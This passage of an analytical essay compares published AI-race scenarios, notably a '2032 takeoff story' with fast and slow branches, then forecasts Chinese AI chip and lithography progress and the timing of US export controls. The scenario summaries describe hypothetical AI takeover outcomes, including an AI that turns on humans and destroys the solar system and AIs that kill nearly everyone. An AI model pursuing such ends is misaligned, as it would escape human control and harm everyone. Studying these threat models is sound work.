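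### The slow branch: China wins

Here the breakthrough in early 2033 is online learning, in which copies of a model learn on the job and combine what they have learned. Deploying AI widely now improves it directly. China hears about the method through its spies, and within months several Chinese companies have invented their own versions. Neither country can automate AI research yet, because the models are still worse than most of the companies' researchers at choosing experiments.

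In late 2033 the two governments hold a summit and agree to ban military AI that acts without human approval, along with some uses of AI in biology and chemistry. Both then secretly break the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other is doing the same.

China takes the lead in AI chip production in early 2034, with robots building and helping to run its new chip factories. Later that year Washington decides that it is losing and becomes less careful about hiding its sabotage. American hackers get into Chinese datacentres, and after a few months China finds out. It retaliates by blockading Taiwan and using its own spies, who are much better placed than the American ones. The United States has moved a good deal of chip production home by this time, but the blockade still cuts its supply of new AI chips by 40%.

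The sabotage slows both countries, but China automates AI research in late 2034, and by April 2035 its AI researchers are superintelligent. They are well aligned, because the technology has changed little and a decade of safety research still applies to it. For two months China divides their work about equally between making AI more capable and keeping it aligned. In June it trains a superintelligence that is cheap enough to use everywhere.

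The United States is four months behind. It attacks Chinese datacentres from inside the country with smuggled drones and military robots, but it can't stop the training run. China's leaders give the new AI control of nearly a billion robots, and the robot economy starts doubling every month. By the time the United States threatens to strike, the AI has built air defences that can stop intercontinental missiles, and the United States surrenders.

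China then controls the world. The Chinese AI reserves 90% of the galaxies for a civilisation based on Chinese philosophy and gives the other 10% to everyone else, with rules against causing suffering. Kokotajlo thought this ending was plausible, and perhaps the most likely one, but was "quite worried about much worse outcomes". Dean replied that a much worse ending would probably require Chinese leaders who value suffering for its own sake. That condition seems too strict, since people can suffer terribly under rulers who are merely indifferent to them.

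Dean says he doesn't think China is inherently more likely than the United States to keep control of its AI. The outcomes differ because he expects a fast takeoff to favour the United States and make control harder, and a slow one to favour China and make control easier.

### Does China really overtake?

In Dean's scenario, the Western supply chain makes twice as much AI computing power as China in early 2031, adjusted for chip quality, down from ten times as much six years earlier. The gap shrinks fivefold in six years, which means Chinese output grows about 31% a year faster than Western output. At that rate, China needs another 2.6 years to catch up. Dean rounds these figures to 30% and 2.5 years, which puts parity in the second half of 2033.

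Dean's figures put Chinese output level with Western output in early 2034, although he says that China has taken the lead. Chinese output starts at half the Western level in 2031 and grows eightfold by early 2034, while Western output grows fourfold.

His prices help explain the difference. American companies pay $2,500 for chips equal to one H100, and Chinese companies pay $500. The United States spends two to three times as much on AI chips as China does, but at those prices China still gets 1.7 to 2.5 times as many H100 equivalents. Both sets of figures can be right if American companies buy only 40–60% of what the Western supply chain makes and the rest goes to other countries. China would then be level with the West as a whole and well ahead of the United States.

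This lead is less secure because more than half of the price difference is profit. An American chip costs $1,000 to make, only twice as much as a Chinese one, and Chinese suppliers sell at cost. If the US government feared losing, it could force American suppliers to cut their prices, but this would help only if factories could make more chips.

The other weakness is that a country's AI runs on all the chips it has, including those from earlier years. At Dean's growth rates, the West makes nearly one and a half times as many chips as China in total from 2031 through 2033, and it starts with more. China could therefore lead in production for a year or more before it leads in total computing power, unless old chips wear out or become useless very quickly.

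If China's growth came just one year later than in the story, the West would still be making twice as much as China in early 2034. Dean now expects Chinese lithography to take longer than he wrote, so China would probably overtake the West later too.

### How it differs from *AI 2027*

| | *AI 2027* | 2032 story, fast branch | 2032 story, slow branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The US, by a few months; in the slowdown ending the lead disappears for a time | The US | The US at first, then China from 2034 |
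| Who steals or sabotages | China steals an American model; the US responds with cyberattacks | Chinese spies get algorithms and code, but too late to help | Both spy; the US steps up sabotage in late 2034; China retaliates and blockades Taiwan |
| What decides the outcome | The leading project's chips, and whether it stops using a misaligned AI | One company's discovery, and its failure to align the result | Production of chips and robots, and the number of researchers |
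| Automated coding to superintelligence | Nine months | About eight months | 29 months |
| How long governments have | About four months after the White House becomes alarmed | A few months, and Washington knows little | About two years after the 2033 summit |
| How it ends | AIs kill nearly everyone, or a coup removes the Chinese government | The AI outgrows its fondness for humans and destroys the solar system | The US surrenders and China controls the world |

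The fast branch is close to *AI 2027* set six years later. Dean's slow branch would have taken about 18 months without interference, so the sabotage seems to add most of a year.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds two strong American rivals to the *AI 2027* story and keeps the date at 2027. According to its introduction, events would unfold much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on the speed of takeoff than on when it starts.

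Dean's fast branch fits this claim well. Western chip output was ten times China's in 2025, but at his growth rates it is less than 30% higher by January 2033. China still loses, because a single company gets from automated coding to superintelligence before anyone else can react.

The slow branch fits it less well. If the same 29 months had started in January 2027, they would have ended in mid-2029, when the West was still making about three times as much AI computing power as China. China would also have had far fewer robots. On these numbers, a Chinese victory requires both a late start and a slow takeoff.

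### Would the United States surrender?

The surrender is the hardest part of the slow branch to believe. A commenter on *A 2032 Takeoff Story* objected that an industrial lead gives little protection against cheap and very destructive weapons. A country that can shoot down missiles still has to worry about a nuclear bomb in a shipping container or an engineered disease. The United States would have AI only a few months behind China's, which could help it design such weapons. By threatening to use them, it could gain time to finish its own superintelligence.

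The reader compared this with North Korea in 1994. The United States was vastly stronger, but it did not attack North Korea's nuclear facilities because North Korean artillery could destroy Seoul, and North Korea later built a nuclear bomb.

Dean's timetable strengthens the objection. The Chinese AI finishes training in June 2035, and the United States surrenders before the end of the year. Even an economy that doubles every month grows only 64-fold in six months. That might produce very many interceptors, but the AI also has to find or block every other means of retaliation, and Dean describes only air defence. If it can't, the more likely result is two superpowers that each have superintelligence and can't safely attack each other.

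Another reader questioned whether China's electricity matters so much. By this reader's estimate, solar panels and batteries for a $20,000 chip would cost about $4,100, and American companies could buy both on the world market. Someone else accepted the arithmetic but said that American rules stop people from building power plants where companies need them. Dean's prices also weaken the first reader's argument. By 2034 an H100's worth of computing power costs American companies $2,500, which is less than the panels and batteries would cost if chips still needed as much electricity for the same work. Newer chips would probably need much less, but power would still be a larger share of the bill than it is today.

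A third reader doubted that continual learning would arrive all at once in 2033. Trillions of dollars in revenue would be easier to explain if AI had been gradually improving at learning on the job for years. In that case, there might be no breakthrough for newspapers to report and nothing to prompt a summit between the two governments before humans had lost most of their influence.

### How much weight can the story bear?

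Dean's method tends to produce a smooth story. He extended trends in revenue, computing power and coding ability for several years, marked milestones on a whiteboard, and adjusted them until he reached automated coding. The AI 2027 team had taught a similar method at a workshop 18 months earlier. The team asked each writer for a story so plausible that no equally detailed alternative seemed more likely.

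The speed of the work also shows in mismatches between Dean's summary and the full story. The summary puts China's domestic DUV in 2028–30 instead of late 2027, unemployment at 7–8% instead of 10%, and the share of galaxies China gives away at 5% instead of 10%. None of these slips changes the plot, though the DUV date affects the forecast for Chinese chips.

The slow branch depends heavily on the timing of Chinese lithography and of widespread humanoid robots, and Dean lists both among the questions that most need better answers. He also asks whether unemployment might lead governments to slow AI down and perhaps work with China. In his story, voters get limits on AI companions and on dismissals, but the race continues.

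### Other stories that reach the 2030s

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* also has a real contest between the United States and China in the 2030s, but nobody wins it. The story is more about slow takeoff than late AGI. In 2027 Anthropic builds a model that it believes to be AGI, and by 2028 AI is superhuman at coding and mathematics. The world still changes slowly, because AI research needs expensive experiments and the models remain no better than humans at long, vaguely defined tasks.

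Both countries spend these years ending their dependence on Taiwan's chips. The United States can make all the chips it needs by 2034, and China is on course to do so sooner, though with technology a year or two behind. Beijing puts off dealing with Taiwan until the mid-2030s because it expects a milder reaction once Americans no longer need the island's chips. In Dean's story, a blockade still cuts off 40% of America's new chips in late 2034, so China would have lost useful leverage by waiting.

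Here the United States also overtakes China in robotics. Its robotics boom comes slightly before China's and wipes out the Chinese lead in industrial robots. In 2034 the Communist Party tells citizens to accept stagnant living standards while the state pours resources into catching up. That same year the United States completes a working missile defence. In Dean's story, China uses such a shield to force a surrender, but here the contest continues.

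The two countries come closest to open conflict in 2037, when each fires high-speed weapons at the other's unmanned factories on Mars. AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system before the weapons arrive. By 2040 neither government has beaten the other, and humans in both countries have lost nearly all influence over events. Once robots make their people unnecessary, some smaller states treat them appallingly. North Korea lets much of its population starve, which illustrates that a very bad outcome can happen with little deliberate cruelty.

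Whether this stalemate is believable depends on what superintelligence can do. One reader complained that progress seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030, and expected superintelligence to take only a year or two to build a robot economy that grows as fast as grass. The author replied that AI keeps getting smarter in the story, but a lack of intelligence no longer holds the economy back. If the reader is right, a lead of a few months could still be decisive in the late 2030s, as it is in Dean's slow branch.

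Many other published scenarios stop at or before 2030, including the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In one of its five scenarios, the United States controls the most advanced systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* runs through the 2030s, but only because the American and Chinese governments in its scenario delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

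*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes what the years before a late AGI might look like if the technology stalled. In its "Plateau" scenario, good training data runs short and investors withdraw. By late 2026, defence analysts no longer expect AI to give either the United States or China a decisive military advantage, and talk of an AI arms race has mostly faded, although the trade war continues. In one of the scenario's two endings, a wave of AI-driven hacking leads the United States, the European Union and China to pass matching laws in 2028 against openly publishing powerful models.

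The scenario ends in 2029, before any AGI, but its 2030s would start very differently from Dean's, with AI companies earning trillions and both governments already years into preparing for a contest. If AGI is late because AI has stalled, there may be much less money for chips and robots, and the two governments could enter the decade with little interest in racing.

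## When could China make enough advanced AI chips of its own?

In Dean's slow branch, China wins because its chip factories catch up with the West's by early 2034. Most published forecasts imply a later date. In late 2026 China designs capable AI chips but makes few of them, and it relies on Dutch machines to print them. In the most detailed public forecast, China produces chips at scale with its own DUV machines in the mid-2030s and with its own EUV machines in the late 2030s.

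News about Chinese chips often conflates three achievements. A working prototype shows only that a chipmaking machine can function. Mass production means factories use the machine to make large numbers of chips at an acceptable cost. Parity would mean China makes as much AI computing power each year as the US supply chain does, counting both the number of chips and the power of each.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that American AI chips depend on manufacturers and sole suppliers across Asia and Europe. China would have to replace nearly all of them by itself. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to that kind of self-sufficiency.

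### What China can make in late 2026

Design is probably the step where China is closest to the frontier. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C are among the most powerful chips made at 7 nanometres. (The number names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips (Fortune, 2025). The main weakness is the software that engineers use to lay out and check a design. Huawei wants to replace the American programs, but *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it has to start almost from scratch.

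Factories, or fabs, then print the design onto silicon wafers, and China is weakest at this step. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025. The share was over 40% for machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films on them, but only 18% for lithography, and most of that lithography equipment was for older chips and packaging.

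For advanced chips, Chinese fabs use ASML's immersion DUV machines, which focus light through a thin layer of water. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a Chinese state-backed company had started making its own. The company expects to make only about five machines in 2026 and hopes for 20 in 2027, while ASML installs about 130 a year. The first five are going to Chinese chipmakers for testing. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and component delays have limited output. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Financial Times* compared an earlier machine, made by engineers who have since joined the company, to an ASML model from 2008.

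A DUV machine can print 28-nanometre features in one exposure. To make 7-nanometre chips with DUV, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses multipatterning, which splits a layer's pattern into several simpler ones and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce errors, so costs rise and yields fall.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a standard model it equals e^(−AD), where A is the area of a chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of phone processors measuring one square centimetre would work, but only 30% of AI chips measuring six. Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the broken parts. Even so, SMIC could have a process reliable enough for phone processors but not for AI chips.

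This may be its position now. SMIC's newest process, N+3, makes the Kirin 9030 processor for Huawei's phones. SMIC does not publish its yields, but *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that it has apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nanometres. TSMC is already producing chips at 2 nanometres.

SMIC is also adding capacity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC would be able to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend chips need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei can therefore expand Ascend production for a while by taking a larger share of SMIC's wafers, which leaves fewer for phones and other products. After that, further growth will require more fabs and machines.

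An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. HBM was the tightest constraint on production in 2025. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but had enough HBM to finish only 200,000–300,000 chips. The shortage has eased somewhat. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR entered mass production in March 2026 with 128 gigabytes of Chinese-made HBM. But the chip analyst Lennart Heim, quoted by The Wire China, says the 950PR's memory is slower than that of Nvidia's H200, a chip launched in 2023.

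The evidence on CXMT, the Chinese memory maker that Huawei works with, is weaker. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion piece against export controls, said CXMT would make 15% of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, by 2026. It also said CXMT had stockpiled enough older Japanese equipment to start making HBM. However, a large share of the DRAM market doesn't show that a company can make good HBM in volume.

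Packaging, which joins the dies and the memory into one unit, needs much less precise lithography than making the dies does. SMEE, China's oldest lithography firm, has sold machines for it commercially. Nobody outside the industry seems to know how many Ascend chips China has both made and packaged at home, because TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

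Developers then have to get their models to run well on the finished chip. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Its specifications are closer to the H100's than that, and immature software probably explains some of the difference. Nvidia has spent years building CUDA, the software framework for its chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers had used Western hardware for more than 90% of a sample of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024. Time and practice can fix this problem. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on its 950DT chips in 2027.

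### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of China's AI chip output in 2025 differ fivefold. The US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips, while Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell a million. Both had reasons to prefer their own figure. The Commerce Department runs the export controls, and Nvidia was asking for permission to sell to China, arguing that Huawei was a dangerous competitor. The Wire China obtained Nvidia's report and found that the numbers in it came from outside research groups.

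According to Epoch AI, Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3% after adjusting for performance. Some of those chips may still contain dies from TSMC, so SMIC's contribution could be smaller.

Huawei now plans a new generation of Ascend chips every year. In September 2026 it brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and the 960PR by one quarter, to the third quarter of 2027. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) says that the 960 series will have about twice the computing performance of the 950, and that the 970 and 980 will follow in 2028 and 2029.

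Huawei's chips still lag behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists Huawei's 960PR at 8 petaflops for running models in a low-precision number format, compared with 50 for Nvidia's VR200. Huawei tries to make up for this by linking many chips together. Its Atlas 950 system can in principle connect 8,192 chips, but the one it showed in July had 1,024. Huawei also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

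### An EUV prototype that makes light but no chips

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built an EUV machine in a laboratory in Shenzhen (summarised in Jacobs, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). Engineers, including several who used to work at ASML, finished it in early 2025, using some parts from older ASML equipment. The machine generates EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

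By August 2026 it had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. One problem is the brightness of the light. A research group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines use about 600. Each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a 100-watt machine would process roughly a sixth as many wafers per hour, all else equal. Another Chinese group converts 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light and would need about 5.5% to be commercially viable. Chinese mirrors also remain several steps behind those that Zeiss makes for ASML.

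In October 2026, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian news report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the prototype's performance falls far short of commercial requirements. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

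Earlier target dates now look too optimistic. CSIS described an alleged Huawei plan to make 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2026 and reach volume production in 2027. Chinese media had suggested trial production in 2025. These reports may not all concern the same project, but in late 2026 China still had no EUV machine that could print a chip.

### When will Chinese machines reach mass production?

ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with EUV in 2019. Most of the work in those 13 years went into making the machines reliable, fast and cheap enough to run all day in a fab. Some working machines never get that far. China's Xizhi machine, for example, draws circuits with an electron beam, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that it is far too slow for volume production because it covers the wafer point by point.

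Low, Turner and Dean use ASML's history to forecast China's progress. (Dean also wrote the 2032 story, in which China succeeds much sooner.) They measure how long each stage took the first time, then add that interval to a comparable date in China. One method counts from when each country began research or sales, and the other matches China's 2025 prototypes to old ASML machines.

| Goal | Original interval | Starting point in China | Forecast |
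|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips at scale with Chinese DUV | 1988–2018: first DUV research machine to TSMC's 7 nm production | 2002: SMEE founded | 2032 |
| | 1991–2018: ASML's first DUV machine to the same production | 2011: SMEE's first comparable machine | 2038 |
| | 2007–2015: comparable ASML machine to one capable of 7 nm | 2025: DUV prototype | 2033 |
| | 2007–2018: comparable ASML machine to TSMC's 7 nm production | 2025: DUV prototype | 2036 |
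| 5 nm chips at scale with Chinese EUV | 1997–2020: industry consortium to TSMC's 5 nm production | 2015: "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| | The same 23 years | 2021: serious development begins | 2044 |
| | 2008–2020: later demonstration machine to 5 nm production | 2025: Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| | 2006–2020: early demonstration machine to 5 nm production | 2025: Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

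This method is weak because it relies on one company's history. China could easily be faster. It knows which approaches worked, so it can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to make EUV light with liquid xenon. It can hire ASML's former employees, steal its secrets and take apart its DUV machines. The state will also pay for work that looked too risky to ASML's suppliers. Demand for AI chips is also far greater than demand for advanced phone chips was in the 2010s.

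Better AI could also speed up progress by writing the machines' software, improving simulations and eventually running experiments. This matters especially if AGI comes late, because Chinese engineers would have a decade of steadily improving AI to help them. Low and colleagues say they don't know how large the effect would be.

However, China's component suppliers are much less experienced than ASML's were. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and a delay in one important part can hold up the rest. Even for the older DUV machines that predate immersion lithography, Chinese firms make less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals used. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided Chinese lithography machines whenever they could buy from ASML, so the toolmakers haven't had the use in fabs they need to find and fix faults. Export controls have partly solved this problem by giving SMIC a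 strong reason to help the toolmakers.

These arguments widen the range without clearly shifting its middle. The five DUV machines of 2026 don't shift it much either, because Low and colleagues had already taken into account reports that a Chinese firm was aiming for mass production in 2027. They expected a machine that was good enough for 28-nanometre chips but still some way from high-volume production at 7 nanometres. A better sign of progress would be SMIC using many of these machines to make chips it sells.

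Other forecasts look as if they disagree more than they do:

- In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's own machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so this is compatible with mass production in the late 2030s.
- In 2024 ASML's chief executive said that China was 10–15 years behind, which points to somewhere between 2034 and 2039 if it means the time China needs to reach ASML's level of that year.
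- Ahn told The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that China could manage a one-off demonstration, but that a machine for high-volume production is unlikely within ten years.
- The AI Futures Project wrote in its reply to critics of *AI 2027* that China might make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States goes on enforcing its controls poorly. Strong enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay independence until the late 2030s.

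The dates in the last forecast depend on what counts as success. China could make significant numbers of 7-nanometre chips in the early 2030s with the ASML machines it already has, as long as it can keep them running. To be fully independent, it would also need lithography machines made in China. Some specialists in export policy expect China to catch up substantially only after 2035, which fits the later end of the forecast's range.

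China might also find an alternative to existing EUV machines. Huawei says that a technique called Logic Folding, which shortens the paths signals take through a chip, will help it match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Huawei's target doesn't cover cost or yield. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, but this is still an academic project.

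### How China can improve and still fall behind

McGuire, a former US official who helped design the chip controls, compares Huawei's total output of computing power with Nvidia's. He argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the measure that matters is chip quality times quantity, because a company can make up for weaker chips with more of them, up to a point.

On his most generous assumptions, Huawei made 5.3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and the figure falls to about 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the figure falls to about 1% in 2027.

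In the generous case, Huawei goes from making 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. But its computing power grows less than fivefold, because each Ascend 950 chip it makes in 2027 is weaker than the 910C by McGuire's measure. Nvidia makes only 2.25 times as many chips as before, but each is much more powerful. If Huawei's computing power triples while Nvidia's grows eightfold, Huawei's falls from 5.3% of Nvidia's to about 2% (5.3 × 3/8).

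In this example, Nvidia's average chip becomes about 3.6 times as powerful in two years, which is faster than usual. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that performance on 16-bit calculations, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, or increased by a factor of 2.6 every two years. At that slower rate, Huawei's share would still fall to about 2.7%.

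The early release of the 960 helps Huawei, since McGuire assumed that it would make only 950s in 2027. But even if all 4 million chips were 960s, which are twice as powerful, the share would be only about 4%. Epoch AI's figure for early 2026 also suggests that Huawei is doing better than in McGuire's median case, which has a ratio to Nvidia of about 2% for 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei at 3% of all the world's AI chips, so its ratio to Nvidia alone must be somewhat higher.

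Counting other companies would probably widen the gap. McGuire estimates that Google's 2025 chips add about a third to Nvidia's computing power, while Cambricon might add an eighth to Huawei's.

### How long would parity take?

If China's computing power grows faster than America's, the time it needs to catch up depends on two numbers:

years to parity = ln(gap) / ln(relative growth)

The gap is how many times larger the American figure is now. Relative growth is China's yearly growth factor divided by America's. If America's computing power doubles every year and China's grows 2.6-fold, relative growth is 2.6/2 = 1.3. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 1.3 after one year, 1.3² after two years, and so on until it reaches 1.

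| Gap | China grows 20% a year faster | 30% faster | 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, from shares of the world's AI chips in 2024 | 9 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 30, from Huawei's share of new computing power in early 2026 | 19 years | 13 years | 8 years |

The fivefold gap is the AI Futures Project's estimate for 2024, which includes the Nvidia chips that China bought or smuggled. CSIS projected a smaller gap for the end of 2025, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China. But CSIS didn't adjust for chip quality, and more than half of the Chinese total came from foreign suppliers.

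For China's own chips, the gap of 30 is the better starting point. Huawei supplies 3% of new computing power, and nearly all of the other 97% or so comes from the US supply chain. Including the smaller Chinese designers would lower the gap a little. Starting from early 2026, China would reach parity around 2045, 2039 or 2034, depending on the growth rate. Dean's story implies a growth rate of 31%, which is close to the middle case, but his gap in 2025 was only 10.

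None of these growth rates describes the present. If the US supply chain makes 50% more chips each year, as McGuire assumes for Nvidia, and the chips improve at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, US output of computing power grows about 2.4-fold a year. Chinese output would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year to grow 30% faster.

SMIC's advanced capacity is growing by only a third each year. Even if Huawei doubled the power of its chips every year without using more silicon for each, the total computing power it produces would grow 2.7-fold a year, gaining on America's by about 9% annually. At that rate, closing a 30-fold gap would take almost 40 years. Taking wafers from other products would speed this up for a few years at most. Geopolitechs quotes a forecast from the research firm IDC that implies much slower growth for all of China's AI computing power, about 39% a year between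 2025 and 2028.

These rates will change. American growth could slow if companies run short of money or electricity. Chinese growth could jump once the country can make its own lithography machines and build as many fabs as it wants. But if that happens in 2035 and the gap is still 30-fold, China would reach parity in yearly output around 2043 even by growing 50% a year faster. Parity in the total stock of chips would come later.

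China could still compete before then by pooling its chips. CSIS thought China could probably gather enough for single clusters of up to a million chips, but it also expected that training one leading model might require millions by 2030. If that requirement keeps growing through the 2030s, pooling will help less and total production will matter more.

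## Do export controls lose their force if AGI comes later?

Controls on AI chips affect Chinese AI systems within a year or two, but they lose most of their force once China can make enough good chips itself. Controls on chipmaking equipment take about five years to affect AI systems, but they delay the point at which China no longer needs foreign chips. A later AGI therefore weakens the case for chip controls and strengthens the case for equipment controls, at least until the late 2030s. Some critics argue that, if AGI is a decade away, chip controls do the United States more harm than good.

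### How long each control takes to work

The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on computing speed and on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia continued to sell slightly weaker chips there. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the US Commerce Department found that these were nearly as good for training AI, and the government changed the rules a year later. The December 2024 update covered more kinds of equipment, including machines for making high-bandwidth memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that the update also added 140 organisations in China and three other Asian countries to the government's list of restricted buyers.

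Many of the most important chips and chipmaking machines come from Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. The United States restricts their sale through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American law to foreign goods that contain American technology or are made with American tools. In practice, the United States still needs help from its allies, which have money at stake. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML made 29% of its 2023 sales in China.

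A chip ban works quickly. An AI company needs roughly 6–12 months to buy and install chips, then another 6–18 months to train and refine a model on them, so a ban changes which models China has after one to two and a half years. Before then, it reduces the number of people who can use existing models.

Controls on chipmaking equipment take years to affect AI because they must first limit what chip factories can produce. China has had no access to EUV machines since 2019, and by about 2023 the lack of them was clearly holding SMIC back. With the time needed to install chips and train a model, the total delay is five or six years. Building a new fab alone takes two to three years in Taiwan and about four in Arizona, by one estimate in the comments on Manheim's *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* (2025). Controls on spare parts and servicing act faster, since a fab that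 can't repair its machines loses output straight away.

If Washington and its allies tightened all the controls in January 2027, the effects on Chinese AI would fall roughly as follows.

| Control | 2027 | 2028–30 | 2031–35 | Late 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Less capacity for running models | Strongest effect, on both training and use | Weaker as Chinese chips replace foreign ones | Little effect if China can make enough chips |
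| High-bandwidth memory and design software | Little effect while stocks last | Fewer and weaker Chinese chips | Weaker as Chinese suppliers improve | Little effect |
| Chipmaking equipment | Little effect, except through servicing | Chinese chip output starts to fall behind plans | Strongest effect | Fades as Chinese machines reach mass production |

The last column depends on the forecasts that China will mass-produce chips with domestic lithography machines in the mid-to-late 2030s. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that the concentration of chipmaking in a few allied countries will stop giving them much leverage sometime between 2032 and 2036.

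Because of these delays, a ban on chipmaking equipment would have to begin by about 2030 to limit the chips China has for an AGI race in 2035, while a ban on chips could wait until 2033. Chips also become outdated quickly. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip sold in 2027 would have about one eighteenth of the performance of a new one in 2033. If AGI is a long way off, Washington could in principle sell chips for several years and stop in time.

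### Why a long timeline might reverse the case

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has made the best-known version of this argument. As ICLE summarises it, if AI arrives within two or three years, China would be short of chips, so denying it chips now makes sense. If AI takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then. The controls will have cost Nvidia its Chinese sales and given Chinese companies a reason to compete in an industry that America dominates.

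In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), Thompson proposed dropping the controls on finished chips and tightening those on chipmaking equipment. He thought SMIC was unlikely to get much further until a Chinese company developed EUV. He also worried that cutting China off from Taiwan's chips would give China less to lose from a war there. A summary line in Stratechery's *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs* is more cautious, saying that either ending or tightening the chip ban might be a mistake.

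Suppose that chip controls make China self-sufficient in chips in 2036, and that without them it would keep buying American chips and not become self-sufficient until 2040.

| AGI arrives in | With chip controls | Without chip controls | Who gains from the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | China is short of chips | China buys what it can afford | The United States |
| 2038 | China makes its own | China still depends on American chips, which Washington can cut off | China |
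| 2045 | China makes its own | China makes its own | Neither |

In this example, faster substitution hurts the United States only if AGI arrives within a certain four-year window and Washington would otherwise have stopped selling chips about two years before AGI. If it had kept selling, China would have had plenty of chips in 2038 with or without faster substitution.

In a contest over AGI, the case for selling chips today depends on being able to stop later, which requires about two years' warning. Forecasters have not been able to give that much warning. Eli Lifland's forecast moved about three years closer in a single update in November 2026. The plan also requires Beijing's cooperation. When the United States agreed to sell better chips in December 2025, China approved some imports but attached conditions that protect its drive for self-reliance, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence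 isn’t imminent* (2026).

#### Does the lead matter before AGI?

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They wanted the tightest enforceable controls at every layer of the supply chain if superintelligence was achievable. Brookings answered in February 2026 that progress from scaling seemed to have stalled. It argued that AI companies were now competing on useful applications and price, and that strict controls would give Huawei the top of the world's largest chip market for no good reason. It also pointed out that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a good coding model, GLM-5, entirely on Chinese chips.

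That answer looks much less plausible now, given METR's November estimate of how much AI development at Anthropic had sped up. The conditional part of the argument can still hold, because someone who still expects AGI in the 2040s has less reason to accept the drawbacks of strict controls.

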